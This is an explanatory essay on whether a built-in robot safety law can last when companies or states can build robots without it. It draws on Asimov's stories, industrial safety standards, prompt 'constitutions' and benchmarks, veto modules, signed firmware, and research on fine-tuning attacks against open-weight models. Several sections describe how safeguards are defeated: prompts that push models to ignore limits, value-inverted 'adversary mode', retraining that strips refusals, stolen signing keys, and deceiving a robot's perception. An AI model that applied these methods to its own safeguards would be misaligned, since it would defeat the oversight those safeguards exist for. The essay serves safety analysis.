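# Can a safety law be built permanently into robots if companies and rival states may build without it?

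## The idea of a built-in robot law and the objection to it

A robot law is a rule of conduct that engineers build into a robot so that it follows the rule whatever its owner wants. The idea comes from the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), whose robots cannot injure people because the design of their brains prevents it. The usual objection is that building the rule into some robots doesn't stop a company or state from building others without it, or paying someone else to.

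The First Law of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov first stated the three formally in the story "Runaround" in March 1942, and he credited the wording to a conversation with his editor, John W. Campbell. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), he added a "Zeroth Law" that puts humanity as a whole ahead of any single person.

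### Why Asimov's robots keep the laws

Asimov's robots think with a "positronic" brain, a fictional device made of platinum and iridium, and the laws are part of its architecture. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the information-technology scholar Roger Clarke (1993) treated the stories as a thought experiment in engineering. He quotes the assurance in Asimov's first robot story that a robot would stop working altogether long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. Asimov wavered over how deeply the laws were built in. In the early stories they are careful safety engineering. Later they become part of the mathematics on which every positronic brain depends, and a roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* (1954) thinks it would take a century to redevelop the theory from scratch.

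Commercial arrangements also help keep the built-in law in force. One firm, U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, dominates the trade, although it has competitors. Clarke points out that the firm leases its robots and never sells them, and that it can withdraw any model after 25 years at most, so old robots don't accumulate outside its control.

A *built-in rule* is a limit on a robot's behaviour that is part of the machine itself, whether in its mechanics, electronics, software or trained model. A cap on how hard a factory arm can push is a modest present-day example. The rule is *hardwired* if the robot cannot act against it and the user cannot switch it off by ordinary means. Whether it is *unchangeable* depends on who is trying to change it, since an owner, an intruder, the maker and a state have very different means of altering a machine. In most of Asimov's stories the laws are hardwired,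 and the robots' designers can change them but customers cannot.

### The objection inside the stories

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists at a military research station on an asteroid work in low doses of radiation that are harmless to them over short periods but destroy positronic brains. The station's robots keep rushing in to "rescue" the scientists and wrecking themselves. Officials therefore obtain a batch of robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being but does not require them to prevent harm.

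The company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, sees that the cut also weakens the half that remains. A robot could let go of a heavy weight above a person if it knew it was quick enough to catch the weight in time, because letting go would then injure nobody. Once the weight was falling, the robot would be free not to catch it. The story follows the search for one such robot, which has hidden among 62 others that look exactly like it. When Calvin exposes it, it tries to attack her.

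Several details of this story fit the real problem fairly well. The buyer is a government project with a sensible practical reason, and nobody involved wants a robot that kills. The maker agrees to the order, and everyone involved keeps it secret because the public would be furious to learn that a robot with a different First Law existed. Nobody can identify the altered robot by looking at it, which is why Clarke took the story as a lesson in the need to audit robots.

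In *Robots and Empire*, the people of the planet Solaria keep the wording of the laws but change the definition of a human, so that their robots recognize only those who speak with a Solarian accent. Such a robot can attack a visitor from another world without breaking the laws as it understands them. Clarke quotes the characters' worry that even the First Law "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, the security analyst P. W. Singer (2009) recalls a story of this kind in which the robots commit genocide while obeying their laws exactly as written.

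### The argument in premises

Without the fiction, the objection runs as follows.

1. A built-in rule binds only the machines that contain it.
2. Nobody is in a position to make every builder include it.
3. Some builders gain by leaving it out.

It follows that, sooner or later, there will be robots without the rule.

The first premise is true almost by definition. The second concerns power. Asimov's setting suggests that it would be false if a dominant manufacturer kept control of its products and nobody else could reinvent the technology within a lifetime. Real robotics would need some substitute for these conditions, such as a law that every country enforces. The third premise concerns incentives, and it can be true even if most builders do not gain.

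People draw one of two conclusions from these premises, often without noticing which. The weak conclusion is that the rule is not enough by itself to protect people from robots. The strong conclusion is that building it in is useless.

The weak conclusion follows directly from the premises. The strong conclusion requires a fourth premise, usually unstated, that a rule protects nobody unless every robot has it. This seems false as a general claim. A patient is safer with a care robot that cannot strike them, whatever robots a foreign army buys. The claim is more plausible in war, where a soldier attacked by enemy robots gains nothing from a rule built into his own side's robots.

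The two conclusions therefore need different evidence. A single armed robot anywhere confirms the weak one. The strong one requires showing that robots with the rule prevent very little harm, or that keeping the rule leaves those who keep it worse off than before. Sankaet Pathak, whose San Francisco company Foundation builds humanlike robots to carry weapons, made an argument of the second kind in July 2026. In The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*, he rejected a standing refusal to arm robots because other powers have not made one: "China doesn't share that. Russia doesn't share it." Pathak sells such robots, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but that does not determine whether his reasoning is sound.

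Another objection is that "harm" is too vague to program. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) points out that injury has no universal definition and that a robot may struggle to weigh harm to one person against harm to another. This problem is distinct from that of makers leaving the rule out, and solving one would not solve the other.

### Three ways to have a robot without the rule

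Somebody who wants a robot free of the rule can remove the rule, work around it, or build a robot that never had it.

Removing the rule means altering a machine that already contains it, which requires access to the machine and enough skill to change it. Clarke asked how anyone would prevent, detect and deal with such tampering, and he listed hidden entrances that a programmer might leave behind, such as trapdoors and Trojan horses.

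Working around a rule, so that it stays in place but doesn't apply, takes much less work. A designer can do this through the definition of "human", as the Solarians did. Anyone who can give a robot orders can use another method, which Asimov described in *The Naked Sun* (1957). A murderer tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk, then tells a second robot, which doesn't know about the first order, to serve the milk. Neither robot knowingly injures anyone. The detective in the same novel imagines a warship with a positronic brain and no crew. The brain would assume that other ships were also empty, and could destroy them without knowingly breaking the First Law. He concludes that the First Law, stated accurately, would need the words "to its knowledge".

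A builder can leave the rule out of a robot's design from the start. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the example of *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), an authorised sequel by Roger MacBride Allen in which an experimental robot has no laws and works out its own ethics. The modified robots in "Little Lost Robot" are a similar case, since they leave the factory with part of the First Law missing.

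Better engineering helps with only some of these problems. Stronger locks make the law harder to remove, and a robot that understands more about its surroundings is harder to trick with a glass of milk. Neither improvement affects a builder who starts from a blank design, which is the case described in the second and third premises.

### Clarke and Singer

Clarke published his analysis in two parts in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994. He noticed that the Three Laws, as Asimov worded them, do not require other robots to have them. He added two laws that he thought the stories took for granted. One forbids a robot to act at all unless the laws govern its actions. The other forbids it to take any part in designing or making a robot that the laws do not govern. This second addition would matter a great deal if robots built robots, but it does not bind human builders.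 Clarke concluded that ordinary law would have to make it illegal for people to manufacture a robot without the laws. He did not work out how one country could impose this on another. Where he discussed professional standards for information technology, he expected that legislatures in "many hundreds" of jurisdictions would each have to devise their own enforcement.

Clarke also saw a problem with permanence. Values change, and a later society might inherit robots with the values of the late twentieth century and have trouble altering them. He wanted humans to have some way to revise what a machine contains. This conflicts with the wish for a law that nobody can remove, because someone without legitimate authority might try to use the same mechanism to delete the law.

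Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Citing him for the objection about rival builders requires some care, because most of his case rests on other grounds, such as ambiguous words, conflicting orders and the judgement a robot needs to apply any rule. His evidence is also fiction. Invented cases can reveal a gap in a design, but not how often anyone would exploit it.

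Singer objected more bluntly that Asimov's laws are a plot device, that nobody knows how to program them, and that customers do not want them. On the second point he quoted Rodney Brooks of iRobot, which made both a robot vacuum cleaner and a military robot: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." The roboticist Daniel Wilson added that the laws are in English, which no one can program. That remark is now dated because current AI models take instructions in plain English, though they may not follow them reliably.

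Singer considered the complaint about customers the most important. Militaries arm Reaper drones with Hellfire missiles to harm people. He wrote that the military funded much of robotics research and wanted the opposite of each law: robots that can kill, that refuse orders from strangers, and that commanders can send to their destruction. *Weaponising* a robot here means fitting it with a weapon, or designing or using it to injure people.

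Evidence from the same period partly supports him. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) report in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's research office, that Congress had set targets for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. These targets show strong demand for unmanned machines, but they are weaker evidence of demand for machines that kill. Militaries also use robots to save lives, and a bomb-disposal robot could do its job without breaking the First Law. According to press reports that Lin and colleagues cite, the United States had deployed more than 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan by 2007, and these had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs.

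Lin and colleagues also complicate Singer's picture, because they want designers to program robots to follow the laws of war and a commander's rules of engagement. They hope that such a robot would commit fewer crimes than a frightened or vengeful soldier. A builder who omits the First Law may thus replace it with a rule that permits lawful killing. In Terry Pratchett's comic novel *Going Postal* (2004), a golem adds a similar exception, "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority", when the hero, a con man, protests that it must not harm a human being.

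A human operator may still control every shot a weaponised robot fires, but an *autonomous weapon system*, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*, by Yuanyue Dang, reported that a July 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, said militarised humanoid robots "clearly violate" the First Law and called for ethical and legal research. By September 2026, according to a Reuters investigation that TechSpot summarised, the same newspaper was urging researchers to move humanoid technology faster from the laboratory to military training grounds.

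## How a rule is built into a robot and what it can forbid

Asimov gave each robot one brain and put the laws into its structure. A real robot usually contains several computers, and engineers can build a limit on its behaviour into any of them. They mainly use four places: a safety controller that monitors speed and force, the *firmware* (the low-level software stored in a device to run its hardware), the AI model that plans the robot's actions, and a separate module that checks those plans and can block them.

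Following a rule such as "do not harm a human" takes perception and judgement, which engineers put in the software that is easiest to alter. The parts of a robot that are hardest to alter may be able to handle only simple quantities such as speed and force. If so, a robot could have a permanent limit on its speed or force, but a rule with the meaning Asimov intended could not be made permanent.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

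An industrial robot's safety controller typically runs apart from the computer that directs its work, so it can stop the motors even if that computer fails. The main international standard for such safeguards is the International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), also known as ISO 10218-1. The safeguards it lists include mechanical and software limits on movement, a cap on power and force, and speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot as someone approaches. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, the standard also sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, with stricter requirements for the more powerful class. A sensor can measure all of these quantities, and a simple program can compare them with a threshold.

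An emergency stop, by contrast, can respond to any danger a person notices, because the person judges the danger and the machine only has to halt. The button is useless if nobody is near it.

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a short calculation. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then slows at a constant rate and stops in 0.4 seconds.

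- The person keeps walking for the whole half second and covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m before it starts to brake.
- While braking, the robot averages half its initial speed and covers 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2 m.

The controller must therefore begin to react when the person and the robot are still 1.1 m apart. Designers add a margin for sensor errors and for an outstretched arm that a sensor might not detect at once. A slower reaction requires a greater distance, because the person and the robot both keep moving in the meantime. If the controller took 0.5 seconds to react, the distance would rise from 1.1 m to 2.14 m.

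A limit of this kind fails if the sensor misses the person, or if somebody runs when the designer assumed they would walk. A larger problem, which better sensors would not solve, is that the controller has no information about what the robot is doing or why. A force that is harmless from a padded arm can be dangerous from an arm holding a blade. ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine and leaves the hazards of particular uses, such as welding, to the second part of the standard. A robot could shoot somebody across a field while staying within every limit on speed, force and separation, since pulling a trigger takes little force. ISO's scope statement excludes military and law-enforcement robots from the standard, along with consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

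### No-go zones in firmware

Firmware can hold a limit that depends on where the robot is. The robot estimates its position, compares it with a stored map, and blocks any movement that would take it into a forbidden zone. For a drone, that zone might be the airspace around an airport.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes such a boundary for a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, at the Fraunhofer IPA research institute in Stuttgart. The robot must stay inside a square of ten metres by ten and go no higher than two metres. Four fixed ultrasonic beacons locate it to within about two centimetres, so a program can enforce the boundary without relying on the language model that chooses the robot's actions.

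Keeping a robot out of a zone takes hardly more calculation than enforcing a speed limit, but the rule can carry more meaning because a person chooses the zone. Someone who draws one around a school has already decided that children are there and that the machine should keep away, so the firmware needs only the coordinates.

That judgement is fixed when the zone is drawn. The zone does not follow a child who leaves the school, and it does not restrict what the robot does in permitted space. A robot standing legally outside the boundary could throw or fire something across it. The limit also depends on correct position data, so a lost or falsified signal can defeat it even when the rule is intact.

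### Rules given to the AI model

General-purpose robots, which companies design for many tasks but not as weapons, increasingly take orders in ordinary language. An AI model interprets the order, analyses the camera images and chooses the next step. An engineer can therefore add a safety rule in plain English to the model's prompt, the text the model processes with each request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind used a *robot constitution*, a list of rules placed ahead of every request. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write most of the rules. They used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a chainsaw or a small child, to photographs of ordinary homes and offices, then asked a model for rules to prevent an accident in the resulting scene. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at any living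 being.

The team also used a model to amend rules. The model generated a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, reworded the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making the cut that saves a patient, so the amended version allowed for minimising harm.

The researchers compared constitutions using a test called the ASIMOV benchmark, which they built from the altered images, hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. The model receives a scene and an instruction and judges whether the instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution. Its score is the share of its answers that agree with human raters, and guessing scores about 50%. In "adversary mode", the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution it had. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a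 leading Google model.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline score of 84.3% can mislead, because in normal mode the best constitution improved on no constitution by only about four percentage points. Most of the gain in the average came from adversary mode. Even the normal-mode comparison slightly favors constitutions, because Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model without one had to answer a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable. Amendment helped many constitutions but made the Three Laws worse.

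The best constitution had 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. That is a lot for a person to check and for a robot to process before it moves. A shorter constitution with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%.

The researchers suspect that long constitutions resist a hostile model because they are specific. Even a model with inverted values can apply a rule against leaving a fenced area, because the rule requires no judgment about right and wrong. A very short constitution built around the idea of a good person scored 88.8% in normal mode but only 61.3% in adversary mode, because it left the model to decide what a good person would do. The same trade-off between firmness and breadth therefore appears in the AI model itself, apart from any hardware.

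Specific rules can also fail. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. It also classified an egg as a living thing, which the researchers considered a moral question and not clearly a mistake.

### From recognising danger to obeying a limit

The benchmark's second version tests whether models can recognise danger and respect the limits of a particular robot body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best models were right about the effect of a proposed action only 74% of the time. Recognising danger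 in video was harder, and GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower than on text.

The image test is the closest to a built-in rule. A model is told its robot's limits, for example that it cannot lift more than 20 kg and must use both arms for anything over 10 kg, and is then asked to point to the objects it can safely pick up. Models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These rates do not predict accidents in 2026, because the models are now a year old and were pointing at pictures, not moving a robot. They do show that a model can describe a danger well and still fail to apply a stated physical limit.

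Jindal and colleagues added 200 worked examples to a robotics model's training, then penalised it for pointing at forbidden objects. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they tested. But the model learned to follow physical limits supplied in its instructions, so whoever writes the instructions still chooses those limits.

The newest version is ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced on 30 July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the software that controls a robot's movements, and whether it can predict that a task is impossible and ask for human help when unsure. Google itself reports, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), that its new planning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and restarted it only when the area was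 clear.

A good result on such a test would not make the model a safety controller. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar stopping feature in an earlier model and warns that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model's behaviour but does not certify the complete machine or determine what that machine may do at a particular site.

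Bajrami and colleagues gave language models rules of a kind that a safety controller handles easily. They prompted the model to limit the robot to 30% of its maximum speed if a person came within one metre, and to stop it if the person came within half a metre. Other rules covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace. They ran 40 sessions of 100 commands each with simulated sensor readings, and some of the commands were attempts to make the model ignore a limit.

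Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed almost no outright violations, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Shortening the conversation history reduced behavioural problems overall by 42–57% in all three, but it nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. Only Gemini consistently reduced an excessive speed to the permitted one. Refusing to move at all instead is safe but can make the robot useless.

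These were small models, and the main results came from text, with tests on the real robot still to come. Even so, a correctly built safety controller applies the half-metre rule the same way every time, while the models' compliance varied with who made them and how much conversation they had to process. Speed is also a problem. When the camera disconnected, Bajrami and colleagues allowed half a second for a command to travel to a remote model and back. In the earlier example, half a second of reaction time nearly doubled the distance the robot needed.

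They argue that a model that cannot reliably obey a numerical rule should not be in charge of rules such as "do not hand the tool blade-first". That seems right, but a model that obeys every numerical rule could still misjudge which end of a tool is dangerous.

### A separate module with a veto

Another approach uses one program to plan the robot's actions and a second that can block them. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed this idea for armed robots. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a module that checks each proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

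When the robot's control software proposes a lethal response, the governor allows it only if the constraints permit it. Otherwise the governor substitutes a null response, so the robot does not fire. In Arkin and colleagues' design, the governor also alerts the planning software, so that the robot can look for another course of action, and warns the operator of a possible breach.

In a companion report on a "responsibility advisor", Arkin, Wagner and Duncan say that they integrated their results into MissionLab, a program for specifying robot missions, and demonstrated the prototype on a military scenario. This shows that software can apply a written set of constraints before a simulated mission or weapon decision goes ahead, but not how often the governor would be right in combat. When Paul Hyman, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, asked whether the US Department of Defense intended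 to use the design, Arkin replied, "You have to ask them." A Naval Postgraduate School project on unmanned ships and other maritime systems also demonstrates ethical control, using simulation playback.

Like the rules that Lin and colleagues wanted, the governor permits lawful killing. It depends on other parts of the system for its facts, so if the perception software labels a farmer as an enemy fighter, the governor may approve the shot because that description satisfies the constraints. The companion report also discusses operator overrides, and a governor that the operator can override by ordinary means is built in but not hardwired.

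Robots without weapons can use the same arrangement. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the framework could apply to service robots and that his group had developed a version for health care. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists newer systems, including *Safety Chip* and CORE. *Safety Chip* checks proposed actions against rules about the order of events, blocks violations and prompts the planning model to try again. CORE identifies safety regions in camera images and filters the robot's movement commands accordingly. Because it sets its own boundaries, CORE fixes the problem of the outdated map, but those boundaries depend on an AI model's perception.

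Formal rules can work well when somebody can write them down in advance. Bajrami and colleagues cite a system called SELP, which translates safety instructions into logical formulas and prevents a language model from producing a plan that breaks them. In simulated drone flights it achieved 95.2% safety, against 37.6% for an unconstrained GPT-4. But it needs a separate formal specification for each task, so giving it the First Law alone would not be enough.

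Sermanet and colleagues proposed combining the veto with a constitution. Their "safety brain" would be a guarded and physically independent module that checks every instruction on its way to the robot's body. They did not build it, but they tested a second AI model as a checker in seven driving situations, such as an order to hit a pedestrian. They assumed that an attacker had already tricked the main model into issuing the order. Without special prompting or a constitution, the checker gave the right answer in five of the seven situations. With some combinations of prompt and constitution, it was right in all seven.

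Seven cases are too few to measure reliability. The test also assumed that nobody had tampered with the checker, and it gave the checker trustworthy images. Sermanet and colleagues concede that no constitution can help without such images. Someone could tell a robot that the package on its back is a cake and have it deliver a bomb, much as Asimov's murderer had an unwitting robot serve the poisoned milk.

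### The trade-off between permanence and meaning

The suspected trade-off is largely real for robots as engineers build them today. A safety controller or firmware limit works on conditions that a machine can check from measurements, such as whether the distance is below half a metre or the battery is below 15%. No standard sensor directly detects whether a tool is pointing blade-first. Whether handing the tool over would harm someone is even harder to determine from measurements, and who can change the software that makes that judgement is a separate question.

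A layer that resists alteration can express more than simple quantities. A veto module can hold a long list of legal constraints or rules about the order of events, and a manufacturer could store them in memory that nobody can rewrite. A rule such as "never fire at a hospital" takes up very little space, but it is hard to determine whether the building ahead is a hospital. If changeable software makes that decision, someone can defeat the permanent rule without altering it, as the Solarians did when they redefined "human". Everything that supplies the rule's facts therefore has to be permanent too.

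A manufacturer could also make perception hard to alter by putting a trained vision model and a constitution into a sealed module, and the proposed safety brain is a step in that direction. But present models make too many mistakes to freeze. If a manufacturer had sealed in one of the general-purpose models from the 2025 image test, the robot would have kept a violation rate of at least 38.6% on that test for the rest of its working life, while newer models improved. Clarke's worry that future societies will inherit outdated values also applies to outdated vision models.

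Certification is another obstacle. Engineers grade safety functions by how reliably they work, and Jindal and colleagues write that the gaps they found in AI models will have to be closed before the models can meet those standards. A speed monitor can meet them because its task is narrow enough to specify and test. The conflict between permanence and meaning comes from the state of the technology and might not last. Much of it would disappear if perception became as dependable as a speed sensor.

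In the meantime, manufacturers can combine the layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a model that reasons about safety at a high level and triggers separate low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when necessary. Bajrami and colleagues similarly recommend fixed monitors for numerical limits and a language model for rules that depend on context. If the language model fails, the robot still cannot exceed the speed or force that its controller allows.

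A cap on force is a narrow fallback, but it prevents crushing injuries whether the cause is a software fault, a foolish order or a malicious one, and it works without the robot having to identify a human or define harm. It offers much less protection against somebody who wants the robot to injure people and can choose how, because a slow robot that applies little force can still carry a bomb or pull a trigger.

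## Who can change a rule once it is built in

A built-in rule protects people only while it stays in place, and several parties may want to change it. The owner has physical access to the robot and can work on it for months. An intruder may have only a network connection. The maker knows the design and can send new software to machines it has already sold, and a state may be able to give the maker orders. A lock that completely stops one of these parties may not stop another.

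### What a signature check locks

To stop owners and intruders from replacing a device's software, makers usually design the device to check, whenever it starts, that the software came from the maker. It checks a *digital signature*, a number that the maker calculates from the software using a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

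In an example of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, with tiny numbers, the maker publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. A standard formula reduces the software to a short fingerprint, here 5.

- To sign, the maker raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.
- To verify, the device raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the fingerprint.

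If the owner now edits the software to raise the robot's top speed, the fingerprint becomes 6 and the old signature no longer matches. The correct signature would be 30, but calculating it requires the secret 7. In this example, an owner could work out the secret by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time on today's computers.

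Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how a phone applies such checks in sequence, and a robot's computer can do the same.

1. When someone turns the phone on, its processor runs a small program from read-only memory. The chip factory puts the program there, and nobody can rewrite it afterwards.
2. This program contains Apple's public key. It verifies Apple's signature on the next program, the bootloader, before loading it.
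3. The bootloader then verifies and runs the core of the operating system.
4. If the bootloader fails its check, the phone enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

Each program vouches for the next, but nothing checks the first one, which is why it has to be unalterable.

If a robot maker puts a force cap or a map of no-go zones into software protected like this, the robot won't start after an owner edits the cap. But the maker can sign and send out a version with no cap, and every robot of that model will accept it. The signature shows who approved the software, not whether it is safe. Anyone who steals the maker's secret signing key can also sign software that the robots will accept.

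A state that can give the maker orders can also change the rule. This is an inference from the design, not from a recorded case. A signature that a company produces under a legal order is mathematically identical to one it produces willingly, so the state only needs leverage over the company. At least one government has already penalised a company for the limits it placed on its own product.

The designer decides who holds the key. Apple lets authorised users of its Mac computers configure the security policy enforced at start-up. A robot maker could give owners similar control, or could require both its own signature and a regulator's for any change to the rule. The maker and the regulator could still change it together, and a state with authority over both could make them do so.

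A signature check also protects only the computer that performs it. An owner with a workshop could remove that computer and connect another to the motors. This takes considerable skill, and it is closer to building a robot without the rule than to removing the rule from an existing one.

### When the model's weights are public

The positions of owner and maker are nearly reversed for an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"). Anyone can copy the model to their own computer, where no signature check prevents them from retraining it. The developer loses control of these copies. After publication, nobody can withdraw every existing copy, according to an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

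Filters that run alongside a model help little because whoever runs the model can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial. A rule that must stay with the model when it is copied therefore has to be in the weights. A robot maker can still digitally sign the copy in its own machine so the machine rejects a retrained version, but that does not affect someone who installs the published model in another robot.

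Developers usually put safety rules into a model's weights by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Further training, known as *fine-tuning*, can undo this. Each fine-tuning step slightly adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. According to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), fine-tuning attacks broke conventional safeguards after a handful of steps.

The damage can also be accidental. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's safeguards. A company that adapts a general model to its warehouse robots could weaken a safety rule in the same way without noticing.

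### Training a model to withstand retraining

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* proposed a defence called TAR. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the simulated attack achieves less. The paper reported that models trained this way withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests against 26 simulated adversaries.

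In later, less favourable tests, two research teams found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues cited these findings and decided against using TAR, also because it was delicate and needed a lot of computation.

Other defences have a similar record. A review that Hossain and colleagues cite found that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred. One likely reason is that an attacker can change the training data, the speed of learning and other settings, and a defence that works against one combination may fail against another.

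Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight language models, including five versions with added defences, one of them TAR, against nine forms of tampering. For each model and attack, they searched 40 settings for the most damaging result. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. Without that condition, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but can do very little.

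All 21 models had at least one serious weakness. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully a model complies with harmful requests. A clumsy attacker would often do less damage, but somebody who has downloaded a model can keep trying until one attempt works, and can then share the altered version with people who could not have made it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

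Teaching a model to withhold dangerous knowledge leaves the knowledge in the weights, where retraining can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from ever learning it.

The researchers chose to filter out biology that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and tested whether models knew it by asking about related but less sensitive facts. A simple program searched every training document for terms from a list. One version of the filter sent documents with two or more of these terms to a small AI classifier and discarded those it flagged. A stricter version discarded every document with two or more terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection.

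The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the team's other defences withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Harmless retraining on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

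Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. This figure understates the cost for a robot company that downloads a finished model. Filtering has to be done before training begins, so the company would have to train a new model, which would cost far more than the filtering.

Filtering failed in an "open-book" test, where the researchers supplied the missing information by pairing each question with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models used these passages well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and open-book access together.

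The 10,000 steps are a lower barrier than they sound. The attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Somebody who can afford a robot can probably afford to continue well beyond the point where these tests stopped, and the tests don't show what would happen then.

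The O'Brien and Hossain teams tested language models, not robots, and their filtering results are especially hard to apply to robots. Most language models can do their jobs without specialised knowledge of dangerous viruses. To avoid accidents, however, a kitchen robot has to know that knives cut and that people bleed, and the same facts would help it to injure somebody. Filtering might keep information about explosives out of a robot's planning model, but the open-book result suggests that an operator could supply it in the robot's instructions.

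More recent assessments still treat the problem as unsolved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes people could make to a published model. It advises developers to assess both the model they publish and the many altered versions that may follow. Few seem to do so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, describes AI risk management in general as improving but insufficient. It recommends several layers of protection so that society does not depend too heavily on any one.

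A robot's force limit could be set in a separate safety controller. Retraining the planning model would not change the limit, but the owner must also be unable to change the controller's software.

### How DJI removed its own no-fly zones

A maker can withdraw a rule without hacking its own product. DJI, a Chinese company that leads the civilian drone market, introduced limits on where its drones could fly in 2013. Fortune (2015) reported that a drone near a restricted zone warned the pilot through an app and would not enter. In December 2015 DJI began sending a "mandatory" update with new maps to its drones in the United States and Europe. It was also working with a mapping company to add temporary restrictions, such as around sports stadiums during events.

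On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its US no-fly zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on maps from the US Federal Aviation Administration (DJI, 2025). Pilots who approached one now got an alert and decided whether to continue. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* listed airports, power plants and the White House among the places the old system had protected. DJI had already made the same change in Britain and several EU countries in 2024.

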